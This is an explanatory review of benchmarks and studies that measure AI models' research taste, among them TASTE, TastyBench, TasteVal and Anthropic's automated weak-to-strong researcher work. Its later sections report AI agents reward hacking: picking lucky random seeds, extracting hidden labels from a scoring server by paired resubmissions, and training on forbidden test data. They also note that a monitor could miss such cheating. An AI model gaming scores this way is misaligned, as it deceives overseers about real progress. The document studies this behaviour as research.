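TASTE, a benchmark by Baig and colleagues, consists of pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and a model has to pick the one an experienced researcher preferred. The benchmark relies on expert opinion because few teams would run two four-month projects just to find out which was better.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal. They scored it alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues could then check one researcher's preferences against those of the other pair, who had not taken part in that researcher's discussion.

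Working alone, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49% across all the revised scores. Confidence alone helped only a little, with 59% agreement among scores that researchers had called "strong" before discussion. Agreement rose to 68% only for judgements that were both confident and made after discussion. Averaging two partners' original scores did not produce a similar gain, which suggests that people learned something by talking. In recordings of the discussions, 17% of the disagreements came from one researcher misreading the proposal, and 23% from different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would generalise.

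Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs where the confident researcher's scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often a proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimate human agreement at 77%. The estimate is a little indirect because in many pairs no other researcher had scored both proposals, so they combined scores from two people. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

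The filters make the labels more reliable partly by removing the hard choices. The 77% agreement rate covers only cases where one researcher was sure and saw a wide gap in quality, so it is weak evidence of how often researchers agree when the options are close in quality. One researcher also supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so a model could lose many points by having different tastes from that person.

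Claude Fable 5 scored 60%, the best of 19 models. Chance is 50%, because Baig and colleagues average a model's answers over both orders of the options instead of requiring both answers to be right. The margin of error is about 10 points, so Fable 5 is only narrowly above chance. The ranking of the other models is mostly noise. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, scored 56%, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 48%. Opus 5 rose to 62% when Baig and colleagues asked for its own judgement instead of a prediction of a particular researcher's.

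Models tended to favour the proposal that better answered the question it was written for, although the instructions told them not to. On the 18 pairs where both proposals addressed the same question, Fable 5 scored 31% with the question visible and 47% with it hidden. When the proposals addressed different questions, it scored 69% with the questions visible.

The gap between Fable 5 (60%) and the researchers (77%) is also less certain than it looks. Four proposals appear ten times each. On the 52 pairs without them, Fable 5 scored 62% and the researchers agreed about 70% of the time. An eight-point gap on so few pairs could easily be due to chance.

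One objection to TASTE is that neither the researchers nor the models had time to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, which is about ten minutes per proposal. Someone choosing a project for the next four months would read the related work and perhaps run a small test first. The models worked only from the proposals and instructions, with no discussion partner. More time might well help, since Fable 5 improved from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the highest setting, although most other models showed no such gain.

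This objection is strong against reading TASTE as a contest between models and people, because it compares single models with researchers who had discussed the proposals. The objection is weaker against using TASTE to test whether a model could replace quick expert feedback. Many proposals are sorted by such feedback in practice, and 60% is not good enough for that use.

### TastyBench and citations

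Citations are an easier source of correct answers, because anyone can count them. *TastyBench*, a research update from December 2025, used citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gathers citations. The researchers started with 200 papers from early 2024 on training language models by reinforcement learning, all with at least 20 citations, and narrowed them to 38 on similar methods. Models saw a summary of each paper's core idea without its results and chose between two papers at a time. The researchers then used Elo, the method for rating chess players, to turn these choices into a ranking, and compared it with the order by citation velocity.

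Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly with each of three prompts. The update concluded that leading models did not have superhuman research taste. The evidence for that was weak even then, because no human had taken the test. The update's reference point was a correlation of 0.525, which Gemini 2.5 Pro reached when it could read the papers' full introductions and methods, including hints about the results.

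By 2026, models could usually pick the more-cited of two papers. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models the titles and abstracts of two papers from the same field and period, one with far more citations than the other. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked the more-cited paper in both orders of presentation. GPT-5.4 did so for 81.6% of pairs, and a much smaller model they had trained on citation data did so for 82.7%. On papers from 2025, published after its training data ended, the smaller model scored 83.1%.

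The improvement since TastyBench is partly due to an easier test. Tong and colleagues chose pairs of papers with large differences in citations, and the abstracts they used often include results, which TastyBench had removed. Some of the older papers may also have been in GPT-5.4's training data. Still, the result shows that models can predict citations well under favourable conditions, so the poor scores of 2025 are no longer a good reason to doubt models' research taste.

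These results are also weak evidence that models can choose good research steps, because citations are a poor proxy for the quality of research. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, cite research showing that citation counts reflect the visibility of authors and laboratories more than the quality of the work. A paper can also collect citations because its team had enough computing power to run a large experiment or its topic became fashionable. Tong and colleagues partly address the visibility problem by comparing papers linked to the same faculty member, where the trained models kept their advantage over the untrained ones. But they acknowledge that citations can miss work whose importance emerges late, and nobody carried out the research ideas that their second model proposed.

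Citations also provide no data on failed research. Every study in TastyBench had worked well enough to publish, whereas a researcher choosing an experiment needs above all to avoid those that will not work. Citation measures remain popular despite these problems. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives citations the largest weight in its taste score, 29.5%, and journal prestige another 15.3%. A further 10.1% depends on the number of authors and countries involved, which has little to do with judgement.

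### What each label rewards

| Answer key | A model scores well by | Good choices that count as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded outcome (Taste-Bench) | picking what worked in the recorded runs | a sensible bet that failed by bad luck |
| Expert preference (TASTE) | agreeing with a few researchers | a proposal that is better than those researchers thought |
| Citations (TastyBench) | picking ideas that spread quickly | useful work that few people notice |

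Preference labels limit what a benchmark can measure, because a model with better judgement than the researchers who supplied the labels would lose a point whenever it disagreed with them. TASTE can therefore show that a model's judgement is as good as that of experienced researchers, but not that it is better.

Benchmarks based on preferences can also reward something much simpler than taste, such as matching similar wording. Trehan and Chopra tested eight models on 80 pairs of possible next steps for machine-learning projects. Each pair contained a published paper's own suggestion for future work, which counted as correct, and a suggestion from a similar paper. Models had to choose correctly with the options in both orders, and they scored between 45.0% and 67.5%. A rule that always picks the option whose wording is closer to the project's description would have scored 80%. In a small pilot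 on 23 of the pairs, people chose the paper's own suggestion 61% of the time, but they saw each pair in only one order, so their score is not comparable with the models'. Trehan and Chopra sensibly treat their result as a description of what models prefer and don't claim that the paper's own suggestion is the correct choice.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares models' proposals with the work that researchers went on to publish, so its standard is a whole community's preference rather than one team's. Models often proposed the same broad directions as the researchers but seldom the same concrete approaches. The proposals furthest from human research tended to be weaker, which suggests that they were not generally good ideas that people had overlooked.

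Of these labels, only outcomes could show that a model chooses better than people, because a training run succeeds or fails regardless of what anyone thought of the plan. Taste-Bench has no human results for that comparison, but TasteVal, released a month later, tested experts as well as models. Outcome labels exist only where somebody has tried both options, usually on tasks that take hours and end in a score. Preferences and citations are unreliable substitutes for outcomes in larger research choices, since Pan and colleagues note earlier findings that people's ratings of research ideas often reverse once someone carries the ideas out.

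## TasteVal: models and experts directing the same experiments

Taste-Bench can only offer choices that some agent has already tried. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) let models come up with their own experiments and then ran them. Human experts worked on the same problems with the same kind of chip and the same coding agent. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much experimental compute as the best expert to reach the same result.

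TasteVal is again a test of experimental taste, because someone else chose the problems. But nobody has to guess how an untried step would have turned out and, unlike in Anthropic's TASTE, the score doesn't depend on whether researchers like a plan.

### How a run works

Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn, of P-Zero Research, wrote eight problems of the kind that AI developers work on, such as choosing data to train a language model or making a model resist hostile prompts. Each problem ends in a numerical score, and the best possible score is far beyond what the experts reached, so the test still works on models that outperform people. They keep the problems secret so that models can't learn solutions from the internet, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether the problems happen to suit models.

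The published example is not one of the eight tasks. It involves choosing 500 million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) from a pool of about 5 billion and training a small language model on them. The pool is raw web text in nine languages, including cookie notices, spam and nearly empty pages. The score is the trained model's average loss on clean text, so lower is better. Each language counts equally in the score, although the pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu.

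Jaffe and Sherburn describe a simple first experiment that gives every language an equal share of about 55.5 million tokens and filters nothing, so the model reads the Zulu text between four and five times. Later choices are harder. The next experiment could filter out the spam, check whether the fourth pass through the Zulu still helps, or change the learning rate, which sets how strongly each batch of text alters the model. Each experiment takes chip time, and someone with good experimental taste would learn more from fewer of them.

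In a TasteVal run, the model under test is the Researcher, which chooses experiments and describes them in words but never writes code. A second agent, the Coder, carries them out. The Coder is Claude Opus 4.8 in every run, so a Researcher gains nothing from being a better programmer. The Coder has instructions to follow each description exactly, to refuse if something important is missing, and to report results without conclusions or advice. One monitoring model rejects descriptions that are too vague or contain code, and another checks the Coder's reports for research advice.

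Each run has a single H100, an Nvidia AI chip, and ends after 40 hours of chip use or 120 hours in total, whichever comes first. The Researcher's thinking time doesn't count towards the 40 hours. The Researcher can read papers online, watch results as they come in and cancel an experiment that looks hopeless. It sees its score on one set of data, but a second, hidden set decides the final result, which makes it harder to score well by fitting quirks of the visible data.

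The 24 experts had research experience related to their problems and had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each of them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the expert baseline.

### Two ways to score a run

The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the experimental compute the expert needs to reach a score, divided by what the model needs to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours of compute and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Before TasteVal, the TastyBench researchers had already called taste a "compute efficiency multiplier" in *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*. A multiplier of 2 is worth as much as a chip that runs twice as fast. It isn't equivalent to a second chip,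 because when two experiments run side by side, neither can be designed using the other's results.

Two runs rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at *s*, the final score of whichever run did worse:

M = C(expert, s) / C(model, s)

Here *C* is the number of chip hours the better run took to first reach *s*, or the full 40 hours for the worse run. If a weak model finishes with a score that the expert reached after 10 hours, its multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25.

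This rule can make small differences look large. Suppose the expert and the model both make their last real progress after 20 hours, and the model ends slightly ahead. The formula counts 40 hours for the expert and 20 for the model, which gives a multiplier of 2. If the model had ended slightly behind, its multiplier would have been 0.5. Some of the steep rise in multipliers as models caught up with the experts may come from the formula. When Jaffe and Sherburn cut all the runs short at various points from 10 hours onwards, Opus 5.5's multiplier stayed between 2.0 and 2.4, but they applied the same rule at each cut-off.

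Each model made six attempts at each problem. Jaffe and Sherburn combine the results with a geometric mean, so multipliers of 2 on one problem and 0.5 on another average to 1.

The comparison also fails when a model is much better than the expert, because it measures how soon the model reached the expert's score but not how far the model surpassed it. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with Claude Opus 5 and convert the results into expert units, using other models that they can compare with both Opus 5 and the expert. They use GPT-4 in the same way for the oldest models. So the 2.3 for Opus 5.5 is partly an indirect estimate, and the conversion factors vary up to ninefold between problems.

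The second measure, the performance multiplier, ignores how quickly a run made progress and looks only at where it ended. Let *y* be the run's final test score, *y₀* the score of a deliberately naive solution and *y₁* the expert's score. The run's result is

r = (y − y₀) / (y₁ − y₀)

If the naive solution has a loss of 5.0, the expert gets it down to 4.0 and the model to 3.9, then *r* is 1.1. The model has improved on the naive solution by 10% more than the expert did. To get one figure for a model, Jaffe and Sherburn average *r* over its attempts at each problem, counting anything worse than the naive solution as zero, and then take the geometric mean over the eight problems:

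P = (v₁ × v₂ × … × v₈)^(1/8)

Each *v* is the average for one problem, with a minimum of 0.01 so that a single complete failure doesn't make the product zero.

### Models against experts

The newest models tested were Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This is a selection of the results:

| Model | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
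| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31–1.09) | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |

Of these, only Opus 5.5 has an interval entirely above 1. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused to work on one of the eight problems, but leaving that problem out for everyone hardly changes their results.

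The intervals are wide mainly because there are only eight problems and a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude between them. A tenfold change on a single problem would move the overall figure by about a third. Opus 5.5 is fairly likely to be more efficient than these experts on problems like these, but the intervals are too wide to tell whether the true factor is nearer 1.2 or 4.

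The expert baseline is also uncertain. Jaffe and Sherburn compared a typical model run with the best of about three human attempts, which favours the humans because an average expert would have done worse. But three people are too few to show what the best specialists could do. The experts also weren't allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results, help that many researchers now have, so TasteVal doesn't show whether a model working alone would beat an expert working with one.

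The experts may also have found the set-up awkward. The monitor rejected an average of 5.6 proposals per run in the best human runs, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5. Three quarters of the rejected human proposals were rejected for leaving out details. Rejected proposals used no chip time, but the experts had to learn the monitor's requirements during the test. Across all human runs, the rejection rate was 69% lower in the last 10 chip hours than in the first 10.

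Jaffe and Sherburn checked whether dividing the work between Researcher and Coder held a model back. They let Opus 4.8 do everything itself, and its multiplier was 0.80, practically the same as the 0.84 it got with a separate Coder. Working alone, it launched about three times as many training runs and cost about half as much. They don't report the same check with people, who may be held back more than a model when they can't look at the code behind a strange result.

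A run by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while an expert's attempt cost $9,123, about 32 times as much. Both figures include about $100 for the chip, and most of the difference is the expert's pay, at $119 an hour. At an AI company, a single experiment may use thousands of chips, so saving compute would matter much more there and saving on pay would matter less.

### Why the compute multiplier sped up and the final score did not

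From 2023 to late 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14.0 months. Since the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, it has doubled every 3.0 months, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. The earlier estimate is rough, with an interval of 6.6 to 54 months, because it comes from only six models, compared with eleven for the later one.

Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in this trend than in any one model's multiplier, and with good reason. If the eight problems happen to suit models, every multiplier is too high by a similar factor, and the rate of doubling stays the same. The trend also changed little when they measured every model directly against the experts or left out the two newest models. The date of the break is less certain. When they resampled the problems and runs, the break fell on GPT-5.2's release only 48% of the time, and otherwise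 mostly on a release close to it.

The final score shows no such turn. The performance multiplier doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period, with an interval of 8.4 to 29.8 months. Both results are what one would expect if each further hour of experiments helps less than the one before. This usually happens when working on a new problem, because the first few experiments find the easy improvements.

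The table below uses invented numbers to show how an expert's score might rise with chip time. After its 40 hours, a model with a compute multiplier of 0.25 has the score the expert had after 10 hours, and a model with a multiplier of 2 has the score the expert would reach after 80.

| Expert's chip hours | Multiplier of a model that ends there | Final score | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
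| 2.5 | 0.06 | 0.30 | |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 67% |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 40% |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 26% |
| 40 | 1 | 1.00 | 14% |
| 80 | 2 | 1.10 | 10% |

At the old pace, a weak model's multiplier doubles from 0.06 to 0.13 in 14 months, and its score rises by 67%. At the new pace, a stronger model's multiplier doubles three times in nine months, from 0.25 to 2, and its score rises by 57%. The multiplier is growing almost five times as fast as before, but the score only about 1.4 times as fast. With eight problems and noisy results, a speedup that small is easy to miss.

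The real results follow the same pattern. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the compute multiplier rose about fourfold and the final score rose 2.4-fold. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the multiplier rose about eightfold but the score rose only 1.6-fold. Growth in the final score may also have sped up a little without the test detecting it. The most likely date for a break in the trend was again 11 December 2025, but chance alone could produce a break that clear about 12% of the time.

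Both measures are correct, and which one matters depends on what limits a developer. A company that is short of chips could use the hours Opus 5.5 saves for other work. But a company that cares about one problem and has already found the easy gains will get only slightly further with a better Researcher of this kind. A headline about taste doubling every three months leaves out that the results improved much more slowly.

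### How models use their experiments

Some of the progress comes from greater persistence. Older models such as OpenAI's o1 often found one workable solution and spent the rest of the run adjusting its settings. GPT-5 improved its chosen solution after the first 30 hours in 21% of its runs, compared with 43% for Fable 5.1.

More thinking also raised the multiplier of Opus 5, from 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at the highest. Jaffe and Sherburn then made the model keep working between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. On the six problems they used for this comparison, this raised its multiplier by a further 38% and cost 53% more, although the uncertainty interval includes no gain. With the extra time, the model read more widely, wrote down numerical predictions before seeing results, and decided in advance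 when it would abandon an experiment.

Pan and colleagues found almost no benefit from extra reasoning on Taste-Bench. The results probably differ because a model on Taste-Bench can only think harder about a record it has already read. On TasteVal, a model can use the time to look things up, study its last result and plan the next experiment.

The strongest experts were still better than models at judging whether a result was meaningful. Training the same model twice with different random starting values gives slightly different scores. If the scores typically differ by 0.01, an improvement of 0.005 may be luck. In the best human runs, the experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single improvement smaller than it. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. It also tended to pack several training runs into one experiment, whereas the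 experts usually changed one thing at a time. These observations come from reading transcripts rather than from a count, but the weakness is serious because a researcher who mistakes luck for progress will build the next experiments on a change that does nothing.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether models can predict results, since a researcher who already knows how an experiment will end need not run it. They used 1,173 experiments from TasteVal runs on four of the problems. The model read the problem, the description of the experiment and the earlier experiments with their scores, and then predicted the new score. The error for each prediction is

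e = |predicted score − actual score| / d

where *d* is the average change between consecutive scores earlier in the run, and *e* counts as 2 if it is any larger. If scores had been moving by 0.02 at a time, a prediction that misses by 0.01 has an error of 0.5.

Always predicting a repeat of the last score gives an average error of 0.608. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.211, because the same experiment doesn't always produce the same score. Jaffe and Sherburn estimated this minimum by repeating 24 experiments nine times each. Models have closed about half of the gap between 0.608 and 0.211, and on the current trend they would close 90% of it by October 2030.

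Prediction has therefore improved slowly, by about 0.05 a year. That alone is unlikely to explain a compute multiplier that doubles every three months. Persistence, wider reading and better use of each result probably account for much of the multiplier's rise.

### New ideas

Jaffe and Sherburn also had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and sort 540 submissions from 18 models into four classes of originality. "Tuned" submissions follow a known recipe and adjust its settings. "Composed" ones combine published methods without changing them, "modified" ones change the structure of at least one published method, and "invented" ones contain a part that doesn't exist in the literature.

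None of the 540 counted as invented, and neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most efficient runs, including those that failed. Runs with a multiplier of 0.5 or more mostly combined known methods, and modified submissions were rare before GPT-5.6 Sol.

The experts didn't invent anything either, so this result may not mean that models can't come up with new ideas. Of the experts' submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. Combining known methods is probably the best way to use 40 hours on one chip. The human sample is also small. If experts produced an invention in one of every 20 attempts, there would still be a 29% chance of seeing none in 24. TasteVal therefore can't show whether people are more inventive than models. The models became more efficient than these experts without inventing anything, but Jaffe and Sherburn warn that progress may slow if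 further gains need new ideas.

### Research taste or optimising a score

A sceptic could accept all these numbers and still deny that TasteVal measures research taste. The Researcher gets a fixed problem, a metric to improve and quick feedback on every attempt. Doing well under these conditions takes skill, but it may be closer to optimising a metric than to doing research, where deciding what to measure is often the hard part.

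Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of this objection with "messy" versions of four problems. The Researcher knew that a hidden score existed but not how it worked, and it had no visible scores to guide it. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Both models made their own tests. Opus 5 often built them from public data that resembled what it expected in the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data for testing, and scores on that data often predicted the real score poorly.

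So about half of the measured advantage depends on having a clear metric, though with only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts never tried the messy versions. If hiding the metric would hurt people just as much, Opus 5 would still be level with them. But if experienced researchers are better at working out what to measure, which seems quite possible, they would be well ahead. The trend may be more reliable than the comparison with people, since both models lost a similar share, but two models are weak evidence of a trend.

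A clear metric also encourages reward hacking. An auditing agent found no cheating in the official submissions of Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5 at its highest setting. The most common violation it found overall was training on the visible test data, which every problem forbids. However, the auditor was built on Opus 5.5, and people confirmed the cases it flagged, so cheating that Opus 5.5 failed to recognise could have gone unnoticed.

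The messy versions don't test the choice of problem. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge this omission and use the term "experimental research taste", but the qualification is easily lost. Hall and Myers, for example, cite TasteVal's result as a claim about AI's ability to "self-direct research". Their own test, in which the newest models mostly failed to pick better questions, is better evidence about that ability.

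The objection is right about what TasteVal measures, but the result can still be important. If most AI research is as routine as Anthropic argues, a model that solves well-defined problems with less than half the compute would be valuable even if people still chose every problem.

A bigger doubt is whether the advantage holds at the scale AI companies work at. On TasteVal, a submission usually takes less than ten minutes to score, and Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments per run, or one for every 1.7 hours of chip time. TasteVal doesn't test whether a Researcher can tell from small experiments what will still help on a much larger model. Large experiments are also too expensive to repeat often, so a Researcher that can't tell a real improvement from a lucky result could waste far more than 40 chip-hours.

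## Anthropic's automated researchers on a problem with a clear score

On TasteVal, models and experts each had 40 hours of chip time, so a poorly chosen experiment left less time for better ones. By contrast, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an April 2026 Anthropic study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gave nine Claude agents an open problem in AI safety and let them score as many attempts as they liked. On a scale where 1 is the target, two human researchers had reached 0.23 after a week, and the agents reached 0.97 in five days.

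The agents found better methods than the researchers had. Because every attempt received a score, the agents could have succeeded by trying many mediocre ideas and keeping the best one, so the result doesn't show that they chose their experiments well.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

Developers train models partly on people's judgements of their answers. This will work badly if models start to produce work that people can't judge, such as a million lines of complicated code. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in advance in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by using a small model in place of the people. The small model labels a set of examples, making many mistakes, and a larger model trains on those labels. Ideally, the larger model learns from the labels what the task is and then does it better than the small model, because it already has most of the relevant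 knowledge.

In the April study, the main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with four billion. The floor is the teacher's own accuracy. The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. The score, called the performance gap recovered (PGR), is the share of the distance between them that the student covers when it has only the teacher's labels:

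PGR = (student − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that is right 64.6% of the time has a PGR of 4.6/20 = 0.23, and one that is right 79.4% of the time has a PGR of 0.97. A PGR of 0.97 therefore means that correct labels would hardly have improved the student, not that it is right 97% of the time. If the student does worse than its teacher, the PGR is negative.

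The researchers' score of 0.23 is low but not surprising, because Burns and colleagues had done poorly at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. They had done better on language tasks, recovering about half of the gap with the simplest method and nearly 80% with a better one.

### How the agents worked

The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an isolated workspace, tools for training models, and the code for the methods the researchers had already tried. Each also got a different, deliberately vague starting point. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives the examples of using tools that examine a model's internal workings and changing how much weight each training example gets.

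From there the agents proposed their own ideas, trained models and analysed the results. They posted findings to a shared forum and uploaded their code so the others could build on it. To score an idea, an agent sent its predictions to a server that held the correct labels and returned the PGR.

One of the simpler methods the agents found scored 0.68. It trains the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher is most confident, and then on all of them at a lower learning rate. A more elaborate method scored 0.93. It uses a pattern inside the student that tracks which answer is better, relies most on examples where this pattern agrees with the teacher, and combines the predictions of 16 trained copies. Wen and colleagues wrote that the agents succeeded in many directions the researchers had expected to fail, which is some evidence against the researchers' judgment of which directions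 were promising.

Wen and colleagues also measured how varied the ideas were. They had Claude sort them into eleven families and calculated the entropy of the mix, where *pᵢ* is the share of agents working on family *i*:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is 0 when all nine agents work on the same family and about 3.2 when each works on a different one. A second team of nine, which got no starting points, soon concentrated on a few families, such as training the student on its own answers. That team's final PGR was just under 0.7, almost triple the researchers' 0.23. If the two teams are typical, a few vague hints from people raised the final PGR by almost 0.3.

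In development runs, agents with a fixed workflow rushed into full training runs, so they did worse than agents without one. Agents without a workflow often ran a small experiment first to check the assumption behind an idea. Having Claude write a long list of specific ideas in advance also worked badly, because many ideas that sounded principled turned out to be useless. Wen and colleagues didn't repeat these comparisons at full scale, but the results are some evidence that the agents used judgement and did more than guess.

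### Whether 0.23 against 0.97 is a fair comparison

The two researchers spent their week tuning four methods from earlier papers, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The 0.23 therefore measures how far existing methods get with a week of tuning, rather than what two people could achieve in a week of trying to solve the problem.

The agents also had more time. If both researchers worked seven eight-hour days, they put in a combined 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' 800. The agents compare better on cost. Their work cost about $18,000, including computing, while 112 hours of human work would cost about $17,000 before any computing, at the $150 an hour Anthropic paid researchers in a follow-up study.

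The number of experiments matters more for the question of judgement. Each training run took less than two hours, so the agents had time for hundreds. *Takes on automating alignment* argues that people could have beaten the agents if they had run as many experiments. Nobody has tested this, but it is plausible. When Jaffe and Sherburn gave models and experts the same chip time on TasteVal, even the newer Claude Opus 4.8 was only about level with the best expert. Running hundreds of experiments in five days is a real advantage of using agents, and a company that just wants the problem solved may not care whether they also chose the experiments well.

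The 0.97 is also the best of many noisy scores, which makes it too high. Suppose retraining the same model with different random starting values typically moves the PGR by 0.05. The best of 100 runs would then be about 0.13 above the average, so a method with a true PGR of 0.84 could score 0.97. The same luck would raise a method with a true PGR of 0.23 only to about 0.36, so it can't explain most of the gap between 0.23 and 0.97. Burns and colleagues had also checked their methods against correct answers many times, but they kept their largest model and about half of their language tasks out of those checks.

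### Reward hacking

The agents often looked for ways to raise the score without solving the problem. Getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend or allow is called reward hacking.

Some agents trained the same model with many random starting values, kept the luckiest version and used it to train the next one. Others extracted correct labels from the scoring server. An agent unsure about one test example could submit its predictions twice, changing only its answer to that example, and see which submission scored higher. These agents did this for the five examples they were least sure of. Five labels would barely change the score on a large test set, but an agent with unlimited submissions could in principle recover every label this way.

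Wen and colleagues had also prepared two tasks in which the student judges whether solutions to maths or programming problems are correct. On the maths task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. On the programming task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked.

None of the researchers had predicted these hacks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours. Anthropic reported detecting and disqualifying the hacked entries. Wen and colleagues used the chat task for the main result because it was harder to game, though picking lucky runs and extracting labels would work on any task scored this way. The 0.97 result therefore depends on the researchers having caught every serious case.

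### Other datasets and larger models

Tests on new data are better evidence that the agents' methods work, because tricks that exploit the chat test set don't help on maths. Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods from the chat task to maths and programming, adjusting settings but not the methods themselves. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on programming, which was still double the human baseline. The second scored 0.75 on maths but made performance worse on programming. It relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code.

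Wen and colleagues tried one method on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' "most effective" method, but the technical report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 was apparently never tested at that scale. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of getting the model's own opinion of each answer was too crude. One failed attempt is weak evidence that such methods can't work on large models. But they also found that the agents' ideas tended to exploit features of the particular models and datasets used, which a production model may not share.

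A follow-up in August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), fixed some of these problems. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. For each behaviour, the agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. They never saw the test examples, and a further benchmark was hidden from them entirely. The best-scoring method improved the hidden benchmark for all ten behaviours, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance.

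Chen, Wen and Kirchner also tried something closer to one model preparing its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best solution used only about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The result was much better than the one on Sonnet 4, but the task was narrower. The early version had already had some safety training, Sonnet 5 could change only the data, and the final score came from the same kind of automated audit that Sonnet 5 had been optimising for.

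### When a cheap score can replace judgement

Anthropic suggested that the sheer number of ideas might make up for a lack of taste. The arithmetic is simple. If each idea works with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* independent ideas works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table uses invented numbers to compare a researcher with good judgement who tries five ideas and an agent that tries 200, each twenty times less likely to work than the researcher's. The last column assumes that the score wrongly passes 5% of the bad ideas.

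| | Chance that one idea works | Ideas tried | Chance that at least one works | Share of passing ideas that really work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 20% | 5 | 67% | 83% |
| Agent | 1% | 200 | 87% | 17% |

The agent is more likely to succeed despite its poor judgement if the score is perfect. With the imperfect score, about twelve of its ideas seem to work but only two do, and somebody has to find out which two. Even a small error rate in the score therefore means that much of the judgement is still needed.

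In the August study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner also collected ideas for seven of the ten behaviours from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each but couldn't test or revise their ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, but it was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. For six of the seven, the agents took 2.8 to 14.5 hours to overtake the best human idea. So their early ideas were usually no better than the best of a handful from people, and they pulled ahead by testing and revising.

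Good human ideas didn't help the agents either. Chen, Wen and Kirchner started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and 30 without one, and the two groups did about equally well. Giving each of five agents a different human idea also made no difference, which casts some doubt on the large effect of starting points found in April. Where the search begins may not matter much when ideas are this easy to test. But the human ideas might have been better starting points if someone had been able to test and revise them first.

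An unreliable score can also stop agents from doing research. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes several runs at the research organisation Arcadia Impact. In one, agents had to collect evidence for a blog post, which a judge model scored. The agents worked out that the judge's scores were noisy and kept resubmitting nearly the same text, so the post had barely changed after about 150 submissions. In the most successful run, the agents reached the maximum score almost immediately. Since they couldn't raise it further, they made harder tests of their own and used those to find a better method.

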